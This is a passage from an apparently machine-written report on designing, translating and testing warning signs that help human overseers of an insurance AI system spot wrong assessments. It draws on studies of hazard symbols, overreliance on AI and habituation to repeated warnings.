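That test was reasonable, but methylmercury acts too slowly for it to work. In a badly affected area, people who had eaten the contaminated bread reported eating an average of 121 loaves, which contained about 150 mg of mercury in all, or 1.2 mg a loaf. The conference estimated that symptoms may begin when the body holds about 40 mg. At three loaves a day, a person would swallow that much in 11 days, but symptoms could take up to 60 days to appear. According to the 1976 paper, this delay was probably the major reason the outbreak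 grew so large.

An American case from 1969 also suggests that a readable label might not have been enough. A family in New Mexico fed treated corn to their hogs and ate the pork, and three children suffered permanent injuries. The corn was dyed red, and its label had a skull and crossbones and a poison warning, presumably in a language the family could read.

The conference recommended labels in the local language or dialect, with warning signs that local people understand. In Iraq the label also needed a line explaining why the farmers' own test was unreliable, such as "This poison takes weeks to act, so a healthy chicken does not mean the grain is safe." An overseer who ignores an UNFAMILIAR sign may be misled in a similar way, because a badly wrong assessment looks fine until the claimant appeals months later. If local staff are likely to judge the sign by what happens in the first week,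 the accompanying explanation should mention the delay.

### The radiation trefoil

The trefoil, a three-bladed symbol, has marked radiation since the 1940s. In Gungor's study, 94% of Turkish factory workers recognised it, but in a survey in India, Brazil and Kenya in the early 2000s, only 6% of people could identify it. Safety training and multiple-choice questions probably helped the Turkish workers, but lucky guesses can't plausibly explain an 88-point gap.

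People who don't recognise the radiation trefoil can die as a result. Hospitals and factories use small, intensely radioactive sources in metal housings, and scrap dealers sometimes take apart lost or abandoned ones. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, one such source killed four people and contaminated about 250 others. After repeated accidents, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticed that the people who found the sources had not recognised the trefoil, and that some had never heard of radiation.

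In 2001 the IAEA's member states authorised a project to design a symbol that would mean "Danger, run away, do not touch" to anyone, whatever their age or education. The work took five years:

1. Designers drew about 50 symbols and showed them to children at an international school in Vienna, whose pupils came from more than 80 countries. Some of the children could not yet read. Their reactions helped to narrow the field to five.
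2. Member states checked the five for unwanted religious, cultural or historical associations.
3. In 2004, ISO and the polling company Gallup showed the five to 1,650 people in Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Ukraine and the United States. The sample covered men and women, town and country, and a range of ages and education. Interviewers asked for people's first reaction and what they would do.

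People recognized a danger, but many thought it was AIDS, electricity, toxic material or a road hazard. All five symbols suggested caution, and only the one with a skull suggested a danger of death.

ISO 21482, the symbol ISO adopted in 2007, is a red triangle containing a trefoil with rays, a skull and crossbones, and a person running away. It is red instead of the usual yellow because people took yellow to mean a milder danger. The trefoil stays on doors, containers and vehicles, while the new symbol goes on or near the source, inside the housing. People will see it there only if they start to take the device apart.

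The designers had given up on explaining radiation. Someone who thinks the symbol warns of electricity and runs away has understood enough to stay alive. Similarly, "danger of death" was a wrong answer for the toxic material sign in Gungor's test, but the IAEA needed a skull to mean that.

Designers of AI signs can use only part of this approach. "Stop the agent" might work for an overseer who doesn't know what a mandate is. But the two yellow triangles call for different kinds of checking, and she can't choose the right one without knowing whether the model is unsure or the claim is unfamiliar.

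### Crossed-out numbers and missing training

Manufacturers of medical tests print symbols on the packaging to avoid translating the text for every market. *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols* (Hermans, Monzote and colleagues, 2011) tested 18 symbols from malaria test kits on 293 laboratory staff and students: 96 in Belgium, 87 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 59 in Cambodia and 51 in Cuba. Participants wrote down in their own words what each symbol meant, then saw 16 of the symbols again in photographs of real packages.

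Only 11% of participants understood the symbol for "do not reuse", a crossed-out figure 2, and several thought it meant "do not give to children under two years old". That misreading is understandable on a medical product, but dangerous if it leads someone to use a disposable item twice. Showing the symbols on packaging raised the scores of seven others but not this one. An earlier study, cited by Hermans and colleagues, found that fewer than half of intensive-care staff in either Germany or China understood it. The drawing itself is therefore a poor one for almost any audience.

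The pattern was very different for "biological risk", which 94.1% of participants understood in Cuba, compared with 8.0% in the Congo. The symbol is abstract, with three open rings around a centre. The Cubans had taken a course in biological safety shortly before the survey, and Hermans and colleagues credit it for their high score. But the Cubans were also the most experienced group, with a median of 18.5 years in the job against 4.5 in the Congo. The study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of culture.

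Lack of training is also the main explanation for why South African farm workers misunderstood pictograms on pesticide labels. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (Sathar, Dalvie and Rother, 2016) describes a survey of 115 farm workers in the Western Cape who were exposed to pesticides. The labels carry ten pictograms from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization that are meant to show how to handle the products safely, but 52% of the workers did not know they were there. Only one pictogram, "wear gloves", got more than 50% correct answers (74.8%). Rother's earlier study of the workers found that they interpreted the others based on their own surroundings and social background, because nobody had taught them the intended meanings. Men did better than women on nine of the ten, which the review attributes to the small number of women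 who had received pesticide training.

A study in Portugal shows how easily a test of pictures can also become a test of language. Kanji, Xu and Cavaco (2018), in *Assessing the Understanding of Pharmaceutical Pictograms among Cultural Minorities*, tested 30 pictograms about taking medicines on 50 people recruited at two Hindu temples in Lisbon. Each pictogram came with three possible meanings, written in Portuguese. Only one pictogram reached the 67% that the researchers took as ISO's pass level. In an earlier study of Lisbon's general population, 10 of 15 pictograms had passed.

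The average score was only 41%, compared with 33% for choosing at random among three answers. Limited Portuguese probably explains some of the low scores that might otherwise be attributed to a mismatch between Hindu culture and Western pictograms. The 22 participants who rated their Portuguese at 5 out of 10 or below averaged about 34%, roughly what guessing would give, while the other 28 averaged about 47%. Some of the less fluent group probably understood a picture but could not tell which of the three Portuguese sentences described it.

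The drawings themselves also made a large difference to how well the same 50 people understood the pictograms. Half of the pictograms came from the United States Pharmacopeia (USP) and half from the International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP). The USP's version of "keep out of reach of children" scored 64% and the FIP's scored 18%. The USP's pictogram for "take three times a day" got only five correct answers out of 50, far below chance, so something in the drawing must have led most people to a wrong answer.

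### Why some symbols travel

Despite these results, every country may not need its own symbols. *Paper and on-line testing of graphical access symbols in three countries* (2010) applied the ISO 9186-1 test, which uses open questions, to symbols for priority seats and facilities for people with limited mobility. Results from Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom agreed closely, and showing the symbols on paper or on a screen made no detectable difference.

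Results can agree closely across countries even when comprehension is low, as with the crossed-out 2, which failed in both Germany and China. The access symbols had several advantages over the trefoil. They stood for something that people in all three countries have probably seen on a train or bus. A designer can draw a person with a walking stick but can't draw radiation. People also didn't have to choose their answers from sentences in a second language. The researchers found that scorers in different countries need to agree clearly on what counts as a correct answer, since a difference between scorers could otherwise look like a difference between cultures.

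"Culture" therefore covers at least five separate causes of failure, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | Example | Clue in the test answers | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfamiliar convention | trefoil | "don't know", or guesses at unrelated hazards | teach the symbol, or add one that people know |
| object read literally | crossed-out 2 | several people give the same wrong answer | change the picture or add words |
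| colour with another meaning | red dye on grain | people see a milder danger, or none | add a cue other than colour |
| lettering tied to one language | "poison" in Spanish | scores rise with fluency | translate the words |
| audience never trained | pesticide pictograms | trained colleagues in the same country do much better | train people |

A symbol can fail for several of these reasons at once. The trefoil is an unfamiliar convention largely because most people are never trained in it. But an unfamiliar convention can also mislead people trained in a different one, and retraining them means overcoming a habit.

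Even where training is the right fix, a vendor can't assume that a training video will make up for a bad symbol. Sathar and colleagues report two American experiments by Lesch on teaching people hazard symbols. In the first, people aged 18 to 35 got 88% right after training, and people aged 50 to 67 got 68%. In the second, a few years later, both age groups scored only a little over 40%.

### The four AI signs abroad

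The octagon on the "outside mandate" sign depends on a road convention that some countries don't share. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards, so an octagon would be much less useful there as a quick cue. The white arrow inside the octagon, which points out of a box, could also cause problems in Egypt, because Arabic runs from right to left and software in Arabic usually mirrors its layout. An arrow that points away from the text in English may point back towards it in Arabic, so the designer has to decide whether to flip it.

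The greater risk for the "unfamiliar input" sign is that overseers will read it literally and mistake its dots for a map, which could happen in any language. Some overseers might ignore the dashed grey square for "check not run" because they think the icon has failed to load. Computers often display an empty box when a font lacks a character, and this happens more in scripts other than the Latin alphabet. Both risks are guesses that still need to be tested.

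Red and yellow probably keep their meaning across cultures better than most colours, since road and workplace signs have spread them widely. The IAEA's research used the difference between the two. But a colour's meaning also depends on what else is on the screen. Chinese stock-market displays use red for rising prices and green for falling ones, so a red mark beside a figure would not look like bad news to a trader in Shanghai. This is another reason to give each sign its own outline and words.

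#### Words and letters

Translating a sign's words can change what they warn of. The obvious German translation of UNSURE, "unsicher", also means "unsafe", as does the Spanish "inseguro". A German adjuster might think the sign meant that the accident site was dangerous or that the software was insecure. A longer phrase such as "the model is unsure of this figure" avoids that but takes up more room. Arabic and Japanese have no capital letters, so a signal word in those languages needs bold type or a larger size to stand out.

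The EU icons for AI-generated content have the same problem, because "AI" becomes "IA" in French, Spanish and Italian, "KI" in German and "MI" in Hungarian. In Slovene, *umetna inteligenca* is shortened to "UI", which a software designer elsewhere would read as "user interface". Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, has published Slovene equivalents of the "AI", "AI created" and "AI modified" icons in *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content*. Their use is optional for publishers.

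AKOS had good reason to use Slovene lettering, because a label is more useful to readers in their own language. But a traveller or foreign reader may not connect "UI" with "AI". The Commission ran user tests on its own designs, and AKOS mentions no test of the Slovene lettering. A multilingual set of warning signs would keep the outline, symbol and position the same and translate only the words, so that an overseer who moves between offices still recognises part of the sign.

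#### How people read a model's doubts

People can respond differently to a warning even when it is translated accurately. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models express confidence in five languages and how much people rely on the answers. The models were overconfident in every language, often expressing certainty in wrong answers. They expressed uncertainty most often in Japanese and certainty most often in German and Mandarin. People relied heavily on confident answers in all five languages, but they were significantly more likely in Japanese than in English to rely on an answer despite its expressed uncertainty.

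One likely reason is that Japanese speakers often soften a statement out of politeness, even when they are sure of it. If readers expect "perhaps" in polite speech, the word gives them little reason to doubt a figure. Hedges strongly reduced acceptance in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, but all the participants were in the United Kingdom, so a designer should not expect the same drop in Japan.

The "model unsure" sign contains the phrase "may be wrong", which readers may take less seriously in translation. A comprehension test might not reveal the problem, since a Japanese adjuster could explain the phrase perfectly and still give it little weight. The instruction "Check both drivers' statements" is safer because it doesn't rely on how strongly she takes the hedge. A percentage might also help if the detector is well calibrated in that language, which the vendor would have to measure separately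 for each language.

### Which groups to test, and how many people

The vendor should choose countries where the signs are most likely to fail for different reasons. Its four markets happen to be a good selection. In Germany it can test the double meaning of "unsicher", in Japan the octagon and the hedge, and in Egypt a script that runs from right to left. In Kenya many people work in English as a second or third language, so the vendor can test the original wording on less fluent readers.

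Grouping participants by nationality alone is too crude. The Cuban and South African results suggest that training can matter more than nationality, so new and trained adjusters belong in separate groups. The testers should also record each person's first language, experience and sex. Participants should answer in the language they know best, even if they work in another. Some of the Cambodian and Congolese laboratory staff struggled to write in English or French, which made their answers hard to score.

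| Group in each country | People | Task |
|---|---|---|
| pilot | 10 | explain the symbols without words |
| adjusters new to the signs | 124 | explain the complete signs |
| trained adjusters, some weeks after training | 59 | match the symbols to the conditions |

That makes 193 people in each country and 772 in all.

The pilot is meant to catch gross misreadings so that the designer can change the symbol before paying for the main test. If one adjuster in five would misread a symbol in the same way, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of ten people will do so. A vendor with more than four markets could also run pilots of ten people in the others, and add a full test wherever the answers suggest a problem.

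The test uses 124 newcomers because a group of that size can include two critical confusions and still meet the limit on them, while a group of 59 can include none. This makes a good sign less likely to fail. If only 1% of adjusters would make a critical confusion, the sign would have an 87% chance of meeting the limit with 124 people, but a 55% chance with 59. The larger group also gives a more precise estimate of comprehension. If 114 of the 124 answer correctly (92%), the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above ANSI's pass mark of 85%.

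For trained adjusters, a sample of 59 is enough if none of them makes a critical confusion. A few failures in this group are easier to fix because the office knows who needs more training.

Two judges who speak the language should score each answer, using the same scoring guide. For each language, one translator should translate the guide from English, and a second should translate it back without seeing the original, so that the vendor can spot changes in meaning. The judges in all four countries should also score a shared set of about 50 translated answers. If the Japanese judges accept "be careful" and the German judges don't, the vendor can decide whether it counts before comparing the countries.

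The sign should then have to pass in each country separately. Suppose the comprehension rates are 97% in Germany, 96% in Kenya, 95% in Egypt and 60% in Japan. If the groups are equal in size, the pooled rate is 87%, which meets ANSI's threshold even though two in five Japanese adjusters misunderstand the sign. Pooling can also hide a high rate of critical confusions in one country. Rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 13% average 4%, which is within the 5% limit.

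A pooled rate also depends on how many people the testers recruit in each place. In the malaria study, the pooled rate for "biological risk" was 42.7%, which describes neither the Cubans nor the Congolese. If Hermans and colleagues had recruited 200 more Cubans who did as well as the first 51, the rate would have risen to about 64%, even though people in Kinshasa would have understood the symbol no better.

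A good sign can easily fail when it must pass separately in four countries. If it has an 87% chance of meeting the confusion limit in each country, it has only a 58% chance of meeting it in all four. The vendor should therefore read the wrong answers before redesigning a sign that fails. If three Japanese adjusters each made a different mistake, the vendor can reasonably run a second test on 124 new people and should publish the results of both tests. But if all three took the empty square for a missing character, the vendor should change the square.

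## Testing whether the signs improve decisions

A sign can pass the comprehension test in all four countries without changing overseers' decisions. An adjuster may explain UNSURE correctly in the test, then approve a flagged figure at work because she has thirty more to get through. People can also follow a warning without understanding it, as Google found when it redesigned a warning in its Chrome browser.

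### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Chrome shows a full-page warning when it can't confirm that a connection to a website is private, because someone on the network may be able to read or alter the data. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote this warning in plainer words, changed its layout, and measured users' understanding and behaviour separately.

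To measure understanding, the researchers asked web users whether ignoring the warning while checking their email might give their computer malware or let a hacker read the email. With the old text, 37.7% chose the hacker, which was the right answer. With the new text, 49.2% did, about what guessing would give. The new text didn't improve understanding of which data were at risk. When the warning was about a bank's website, 18% of people correctly chose bank statements with either text, and most thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

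Felt and colleagues showed different versions of the warning to users of pre-release Chrome for a month and recorded how often people turned back instead of continuing to the site.

| Text | Layout | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | 30.9% |
| new | old | 32.1% |
| new | new, grey background | 58.3% |
| new | new, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". This layout raised the share of users who turned back by 26 points, while the new text alone raised it by about one point. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. Half of all decisions took 2.1 seconds or less, so many users can hardly have read the text.

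It's less clear that people were making better decisions. Many of these warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured websites, and Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which ones marked a real attack. They counted turning back as a success because it is the cautious choice. The insurance overseer has no cautious option that takes so little effort. If the software hid her "approve" button, she would recheck more wrong figures, but also more of the correct ones, which are 98% of the total. To find out whether a sign improves decisions, testers need assessments whose right answers they already know.

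### A sound decision test

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace counting how often people wrongly accept or reject the AI's output.

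*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) provides a good model for such a test. The researchers recruited 192 online volunteers who did not have medical jobs and gave each of them eight hard medical questions. Each question came with an AI system's answer, and four of the answers were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of 48. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw one sign each: an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on the words the model was least sure of. Everyone could follow links or search the web, and the software logged whether they did.

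| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no sign | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the signs significantly improved accuracy. Highlighting significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones. Measuring only how often people accepted right answers would have made highlighting look successful.

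In the logs, people who saw a score for each step opened the links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the group with no sign, and they also searched the web less often. Their decisions were no less accurate, but they relied on the model's account of its own reasoning where they might have looked for outside evidence. An office that wants adjusters to read both drivers' statements should log whether adjusters open them.

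Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept uncertainty scores that were overconfident, as many real ones are, so a better detector might have given a better result. The office should therefore test a sign together with the detector that will drive it, including that detector's misses and false alarms. Signs that appeared exactly when they should would make the design look better than it is, as the perfectly placed hedges did in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle.

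#### Running the test in the insurance office

The office would randomly assign adjusters to review the same assessments with or without the four signs. For each group, it would record the share of wrong assessments they approved, the share of right ones they rejected, how long they took, and how confident they were in their decisions. Confidence matters because a sign may change how confident adjusters are without making them more accurate.

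The adjusters should see the AI's figure from the start, as they do at work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of over- and underreliance and found that 20 used a sequential procedure instead, in which people typically give their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers can then measure how far the advice changes people's minds, but an overseer rarely works out a claim herself before seeing the AI's figure.

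Suppose the office hopes the signs will cut the share of wrong assessments approved from 50% to 40%. If all decisions were independent, it would need about 384 decisions on wrong assessments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. It will need more because one person's decisions are related: a careful adjuster tends to be careful every time. If each adjuster judges ten wrong assessments and one person's decisions have a correlation of 0.2 (the value Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their study), the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,076 decisions, or 108 adjusters, in each group. Like the larger comprehension tests, a test this large is a job for a vendor or for several offices together.

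The share of errors in the test also affects the result. At the office's real rate of 2%, an adjuster would have to review 500 assessments to encounter ten errors. Putting ten errors among 50 assessments would be quicker, but 64% of the detector's flags would then be correct, compared with 12.5% in the office. Adjusters would therefore have much better reason to heed the sign in the test than at work. A promising result should lead to a longer trial in the ordinary queue, where the office could plant a few known errors and remove them before any letter goes out.

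### Putting uncertainty into words

Much of the recent work on worded uncertainty builds on *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrasing had a weaker effect.

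Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found reliance rates of 4% for answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". Few writers would guess that "quite sure" produces a rate 40 points higher than "pretty sure". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so they are rough estimates.

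Later experiments have shown the limits of hedging. People rejected correct answers in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, and Rathi and colleagues found that hedging had a weaker effect in Japanese. Microsoft's design guide *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges based on Kim and colleagues' results. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with the system's actual users.

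The "model unsure" sign has the impersonal wording "Share of fault may be wrong". A decision test could compare it with "The model is not sure who was at fault". Adjusters would probably understand both phrases, so only their decisions could show which one works better.

### Numbers, colours and bands

Numbers and colours avoid the vagueness of words but can mislead in other ways. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared the two at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. In an online experiment, 104 people, about half of them students, played customer service agents for a company selling Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI system ranked eight prepared replies. One group saw a decimal number beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the correct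 one second.

| Email where the AI was wrong | Scores of the top two replies | Lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

The lights did worse on the sixth email, perhaps because the correct reply had a red light. On the ninth, both replies had yellow lights, while the wrong one still had the better numbers. The choice between numbers and lights may therefore matter less than where the designer sets the boundaries between colours.

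The evidence is weak, though. The groups also differed, for no obvious reason, on an email that the AI got right, and none of the three differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing nine emails. Every group saw a sign, so the experiment can't show whether either display was better than no sign.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype on 16 potential users, all hospital staff, 12 of whom plan shifts as part of their job. The prototype forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a single line. Another added a lighter band around the line, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain, and an information button that opened an explanation.

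Participants were very good at finding the days that needed a change to the shift plan, scoring 0.96 without the band and 0.94 with it, where 1 is perfect. But they scored only 0.31 and 0.38 when asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts. The band also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. This doesn't seem to have been a useful correction of overconfidence, since they did about as well as before and mostly couldn't read the band. Showing them how past forecasts had turned out brought confidence back up to 4.44, but that increase was not statistically significant.

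Confidence levels did better in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), where 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered every question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additional aids. The 18 people who saw the AI's confidence level beside their own became significantly more accurate, although their trust in the system did not change. They saw the confidence levels only on their third look at a question, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about it again.

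Across all six groups, the AI's suggestions made some answers worse and others better before any aid appeared. When the AI was wrong, people who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When it was right, people who had first answered wrongly switched to the correct answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). A sign would need to reduce the harmful switches without also reducing the helpful ones.

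### When trust falls and behaviour stays the same

PaperTrail is an interface that breaks an AI system's answers about scientific papers into separate claims and shows which ones the papers support. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested the interface on 26 researchers at NASA. Each researcher edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to their sources.

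With PaperTrail, the participating researchers' average trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of its text. Reliance, measured as how closely the edited text matched the AI's draft, was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference well within chance. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure may leave a draft alone even when they doubt it.

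This measure can't separate overreliance from sensible reliance, because leaving a correct paragraph unchanged is the right decision. Planting known errors in the drafts would have solved that. The result is still a reason for the insurance office not to rely on surveys alone. If adjusters say the triangles have made them more careful, the office should check whether they now correct more wrong assessments.

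The NASA researchers and the shift planners did tasks close to their own work, although the researchers were unfamiliar with the Mars papers. Most of the other evidence comes from online volunteers and students, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review of the wider field also used novices. The measures tested in those studies made reliance more appropriate in seven cases and less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six.

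Trained adjusters might do better than volunteers, because they can spot an implausible repair bill and would be held responsible for approving it. But job experience evidently doesn't teach people to read a new sign. The shift planners rated their scheduling experience at 4.8 out of 5, and staff in that study still struggled with the uncertainty band.

### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people respond to wrong AI answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that such notices are among the easiest measures to introduce and have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, by Spearing and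 colleagues, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by specific false statements.

Other results are more favourable. Metzger and colleagues reduced excessive trust by adding disclaimers about a model's limitations, and Bo and colleagues found that a simple, permanent disclaimer can help people answer law-school admission questions and make numerical estimates. A notice may make people a little more cautious about everything, which would help most where errors are common and could explain why the results differ. If a notice led adjusters to redo an extra 5% of all assessments, then out of 1,000 assessments containing 20 errors, they would correct one more error and redo 49 correct assessments unnecessarily.

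A notice that describes where a system tends to fail is more promising. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three tasks. The insurance office could replace "AI can make mistakes" with "Often wrong about collisions involving three or more vehicles", if its records show this. This would still be a standing label, but it would help an overseer choose which claims to check.

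### What people conclude from a missing sign

A live signal also affects how people judge the outputs it leaves unmarked. The clearest evidence comes from a study of news headlines, *The Implied Truth Effect*, in which Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 online volunteers a mix of true and false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw half of the false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. The warning reduced the share of people who rated a false headline as accurate from 22.0% to 18.7%, but for false headlines without a warning, the share rose slightly, to 22.9%. When the researchers asked some participants in the warning group about unmarked headlines, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified them.

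The effects were larger in a second study, where 1,568 volunteers said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning in this study was the word FALSE stamped in red across the picture.

| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| no warnings anywhere | 29.8% |
| stamped FALSE | 16.1% |
| unstamped, among others stamped FALSE | 36.2% |

The researchers had told this group that nobody had checked some of the unstamped headlines, so a line in the training manual may not prevent the same mistake with AI signs.

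The warnings still reduced sharing overall, because three-quarters of the false headlines carried one. On average, people would have shared 21% of the false headlines, compared with 30% without warnings. If people's reactions stayed the same and fewer than about 32% of the false headlines carried a stamp, the warnings would have increased the sharing of false news. (In practice, people might draw weaker conclusions from a missing stamp if stamps were rare.)

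The effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when the researchers also stamped TRUE on three-quarters of the true headlines. This result doesn't justify the green tick, because TRUE meant that a fact-checker had verified the headline. The stamp is more like a mark on figures that an adjuster has checked.

Pennycook and colleagues also show mathematically that a perfectly rational reader would believe unmarked headlines a little more. In the insurance office, 14 of the 20 errors are among the 112 flagged assessments and only 0.7% of the other 888 are wrong, so an overseer likewise has good reason to check the unflagged ones less often. Whether the sign helps depends on how much more often she checks the flagged ones.

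Suppose that before the office had a sign, she checked a random 30% of assessments and caught every error in them. The table shows what might happen after the sign was introduced.

| | Flagged assessments checked | Unflagged assessments checked | Total checks | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no sign | – | – | 300 (30% of all) | 6 |
| sign, strong response | 60% | 10% | 156 | 9 |
| sign, weak response | 30% | 10% | 122 | 4.8 |

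With the strong response, she catches 60% × 14 + 10% × 6 = 9 errors, 50% more than before, with about half the checks. With the weak response, she catches 30% × 14 + 10% × 6 = 4.8, so more errors reach claimants than before the office had a sign, even though the detector works as designed and she may understand the sign perfectly.

Cutting her checks on unflagged assessments from 30% to 10% was defensible, since their error rate is about a third of the overall rate. She caught fewer errors because she checked flagged assessments no more often than she used to check all assessments. If she checks 10% of the unflagged ones, she has to check at least 39% of the flagged ones to catch as many errors as before. She may not check that many when there are seven false flags for every real one, and seeing flags repeatedly may lower the rate further.

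The weak response could still look like a success in the office's accounts, because it saves 178 checks, or nearly 15 hours at five minutes each, and the office won't see the additional missed errors until claimants complain. Before switching the signs on, the office should run the detector without showing overseers its results and record how often they check each kind of assessment. It can then compare those rates with the rates afterwards to see whether overseers saved time by cutting back checks on the right assessments.

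## Keeping operators responsive when warnings repeat

The insurance overseer has to check at least 39% of the flagged assessments to catch as many errors as she did before the office had a sign. She may manage that in the first week, while the yellow triangle is still new to her. After three months she will have seen thousands of triangles, most of them beside correct figures.

Her response could weaken for two reasons. The first is habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus as it repeats. She may stop noticing the triangle, much as people stop hearing a clock, even if every triangle marks a real error. The second is learned distrust. She sees the triangle but remembers that the last ten were false alarms, so she approves the figure. This can happen even if she sees only one triangle a week. In the C-HIP model, habituation blocks a warning at the attention stage and distrust blocks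 it at the belief stage.

Repeated warnings and false warnings usually increase together in an office, because every false warning is also a repetition. An experiment can separate their effects by changing one thing at a time after people's responses have fallen.

| Change | Likely result if she is habituated | Likely result if she distrusts the sign |
|---|---|---|
| the triangle looks different, but is wrong as often | she responds more | she responds about as little as before |
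| the triangle looks the same, but is right more often | little change until she starts looking again | she responds more as she finds real errors |
| she has a day without triangles | she partly recovers | little change |
| an eye tracker records her gaze | she barely looks at the triangle | she looks at it, then approves the figure |

Testers also have to rule out fatigue, which would make an operator respond less to everything on the screen, including things she had never seen before.

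### How attention to a repeated warning fades

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked people's responses to computer warnings over days and weeks, where earlier studies had relied on single sessions. It also tested polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear.

In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the warnings were. Twenty warnings looked the same all four times they appeared each day. Another twenty appeared in four versions: with an added symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle, or with a zoom. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and 20 of these were new each day. Tired participants would respond less to the new images too, so the researchers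 could use those images as a baseline for separating habituation from fatigue.

Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of fixations (points where the eyes come to rest) also fell, from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.25, so three repetitions reduced them by about 0.76. A night's rest restored roughly half of that loss (0.37). Fixations fell about a third more slowly for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, than for fixed ones (0.20 per repetition, compared with 0.31), but they recovered no better overnight.

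People who look at a warning less may still obey it because they already know what it means, so the other experiment measured behaviour. On each working day for three weeks, students downloaded and ranked three phone apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. A warning before each download listed what the app could do. The instructions forbade installing any app that could do one of four things, such as deleting the student's photos or selling their browsing data, and a quiz checked that the students knew all four. Students were therefore unlikely to ignore a warning because they didn't understand it.

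Vance and colleagues analysed data from 102 students, after excluding 32 who had not taken part for long enough. The remaining students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, and over a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. Of the 102 students, 55 always saw the same warning design, while the other 47 saw 16 designs over the three weeks, half of them animated.

| Design | Forbidden apps rejected at the start | Forbidden apps rejected after three weeks |
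|---|---|---|
| fixed | 87% | 55% |
| polymorphic | 87% | 76% |

Fewer than five warnings a day caused the fall to 55%, and the insurance detector would show its overseer more than 20 times as many.

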